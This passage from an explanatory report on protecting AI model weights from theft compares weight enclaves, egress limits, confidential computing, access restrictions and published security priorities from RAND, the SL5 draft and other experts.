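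- **Adding a hidden watermark:** A hidden code records where and when the developer used that copy of the weights. It survived a small amount of further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

The researchers favoured the watermark because it is cheap and fairly durable. It can help a developer identify a stolen model and find where the theft happened, but it doesn't prevent the theft. They also described upload limits as a simple, effective defence but didn't test them.

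### Weight enclaves

The weight enclaves in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues separate the weights from everything that doesn't need them, whereas job isolation separates jobs from one another. With enclaves, the developer can concentrate on a single boundary instead of relying on thousands of job identities all having the right permissions.

The draft calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the enclave, which should make stealing the weights infeasible even if nobody notices the attempt. This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would need other controls if the weights aren't that large, but they haven't yet set a threshold.

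They suggest several ways to keep the outputs small. The developer can put the systems that exchange the most data inside the enclave, remove a model's written reasoning from its answers, or combine results before sending them out. A powerful model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, leaving a less capable model outside to write and run the code. This would suit research done mostly by AI models, which is the main use intended in the draft.

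The greatest burden falls on developers that train one model at several sites. Each enclave has to fit within a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Sites that train a model together have to exchange updates that can be as large as the weights, so staff would have to carry them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some reinforcement learning could work with one delivery a day, but they concede that training across sites may be infeasible. Developers that rely on such training could find these limits far more burdensome than separating jobs within each site.

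Thieves can also get the weights out on drives. The draft therefore requires two authorised people to be in the protected areas at all times, and an escort for anyone else.

An enclave doesn't by itself separate the jobs inside it. An attacker who gets hostile code past the signing rules may still be able to read the weights from an interpretability job. Only the limit on outbound data would then restrict the attacker from copying them out. Giving each job in the enclave its own identity could restrict the interpretability job to the one model it is studying.

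### Confidential computing

Boundaries between jobs offer little protection against someone who controls the machine, but confidential computing could help. In the version RAND recommended for SL4, a protected environment generates the key to the weights and never releases it. The environment runs only audited, signed code and outputs only the model's answers. An administrator, or an intruder who took over the rest of the machine, would find only encrypted weights.

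Current accelerators don't fully provide this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected environment in the machine's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so a flaw in the processor could expose the accelerator. Chip makers also don't claim that their protections resist physical attacks, which is a serious gap for a developer that keeps its weights in another company's building. The composition attacks described earlier remain a problem.

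Researchers have proposed better designs. Ascend-CC, from 2024, lets the accelerator control access to its own memory, so the memory's security doesn't depend on the main processor. A developer could also limit its jobs to combinations of operations verified in advance. That wouldn't require help from a chip maker, but it could make the software more complicated. New security features take years to reach hardware, and the draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

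Even perfect confidential computing hardware would run malicious code if the developer had approved it. Reviewers have time to audit the software that serves a finished model, because it can stay the same for weeks. Researchers change experimental code constantly, so confidential computing is likely to protect deployed models sooner than it protects research.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Reducing the number of copies requires less new technology than any of these hardware measures. RAND recommended it at SL2 because many other controls depend on it. At SL3, employees can no longer make extra copies for convenience. Making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

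RAND also suggested limits on how many people have each kind of access at SL3. At most 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a connection with limited output, at most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could copy them. Experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or infeasible.

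Better interfaces can reduce the conflict. A researcher can often send data to a service that runs the model and returns the result, without opening the weights file. But the developer has to design the service carefully, because a thief could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling even a function that returns one weight at a time. RAND warned that a service that accepts any loss function can also leak the weights.

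These measures still leave some people and programs with access, and a developer can overlook a copy, as OpenAI did in July.

### Why the easiest route matters

Attackers choose their route, so the value of a defence depends on the other routes available. The table illustrates this with invented chances of success. Job isolation makes it much harder to take a checkpoint through an experiment. An egress limit halves the attacker's chances on every route that uses the network.

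| Attacker's route | Neither measure | Job isolation only | Egress limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a checkpoint through an experiment | 60% | 5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Using an administrator's credentials | 30% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Hiding code in the training job's packages | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Carrying out a drive | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Best available route** | **60%** | **30%** | **30%** | **15%** |

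Either measure alone halves the attacker's best chance, from 60% to 30%. Adding the other halves it again, but this takes off only 15 more percentage points.

Protecting administrators' credentials shows the opposite pattern. If the developer does this first and cuts the chance of theft through stolen credentials from 30% to 5%, the attacker's best chance stays at 60%, because copying a checkpoint through an experiment is still easier. If the developer does it after adopting both other measures, the best chance falls from 15% to 10%. More spending on network security would not lower it further until the developer also made it harder to physically remove a drive.

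Real attackers don't know these probabilities and may try several routes, so closing the second-best route can still help. But the example supports RAND's warning that extra spending against one type of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. It also explains why fabric isolation adds so little protection on a cluster where experiments can open the checkpoint folder.

### Whether these are really alternatives

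A weight enclave is a form of isolation, with one large boundary instead of many small ones. Confidential computing isolates a job from the machine it runs on. To reduce the number of people with access to the weights, a developer needs the separate identities and storage permissions that full job isolation includes.

Egress limits also depend on isolation, though less obviously. Suppose the jobs on a cluster send out 5 terabytes per day, and the jobs with the weights account for only 10 gigabytes of that. A single limit for the whole cluster has to allow 5 terabytes per day, so an attacker could send out the full checkpoint in less than ten hours. If the developer separates the jobs with the weights and limits them to 10 gigabytes per day, sending out the full checkpoint takes 200 days, or 20 if it is compressed tenfold. These figures are also invented, but any cluster that mixes sensitive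 jobs with jobs that send a lot of data has the same problem. As with outbound rules, the developer also has to stop the sensitive jobs from passing data to the others.

RAND's measures combine several of these ideas. At SL3, machines that store weights can't also run less secure applications, which is a basic form of job isolation. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail, so a company at the higher levels can't rely on a single measure.

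A developer still has to choose between a strong boundary around the weights and fine divisions among all the other jobs. Once experiments can't reach the weights, separating the experiments from each other adds little protection. The developer's engineers would then usually do better to look for forgotten copies of the weights, tighten the egress limit, or divide administrators' powers.

That changes if the developer also wants to protect the algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, which are small enough to pass through even a very strict egress limit. A developer might reasonably pay for fine divisions between experiments to protect those insights, but it shouldn't attribute the whole cost to weight security.

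### What the published priorities favour

RAND, the SL5 Task Force (the non-profit behind the SL5 draft) and a third group of experts have all published priorities for AI security. The third group's paper is *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, and on a workshop that followed.

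| Measure | RAND | Thiergart and colleagues | Gekker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boundary around the weights | Dedicated machines at SL3, physically separate storage at SL4 | Weight enclaves | Not among the ten most important areas |
| Egress limits | For some researchers at SL3, for all connections at SL4 | A hardware limit on each enclave | Not among the ten |
| Confidential computing | SL4, once available | Needed, with stronger accelerators | Fourth |
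| Restricting who has access | Limits on numbers at SL3 | Vetting by level of access, and approval by two people | Not among the ten |

RAND and the Task Force both put the strongest boundary around the weights and differ mainly on timing. RAND generally advises a company to make the controls at one level work well before investing in the next, so taking inventory of copies and narrowing access come before special hardware. The Task Force concentrates on measures that need years of preparation, because it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND allows for this by suggesting that a company in a hurry start slow projects early, so a developer can fix its storage permissions this month while asking chip makers for better accelerators.

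Gekker and colleagues rank ten measures by importance. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage is first, and sharing information about incidents is second. The third is a framework for controlling what AI agents may do, which has much in common with giving each job a narrow identity. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights is eighth. Neither network segmentation nor isolation between jobs is on the list.

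The paper's separate ranking by cost-effectiveness puts a shared library of security resources first, specifications for expert teams that test defences by attacking them second, and plans for responding to incidents third. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could benefit the company. Independent reviewers knew this when they checked the work.

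These rankings don't include job isolation, but that is only weak evidence that experts think it matters little. The interviews were about priorities for the whole field, and many of the highest-ranked projects need governments, chip makers or several companies to work together. But a developer can separate its experiments from its weights on its own.
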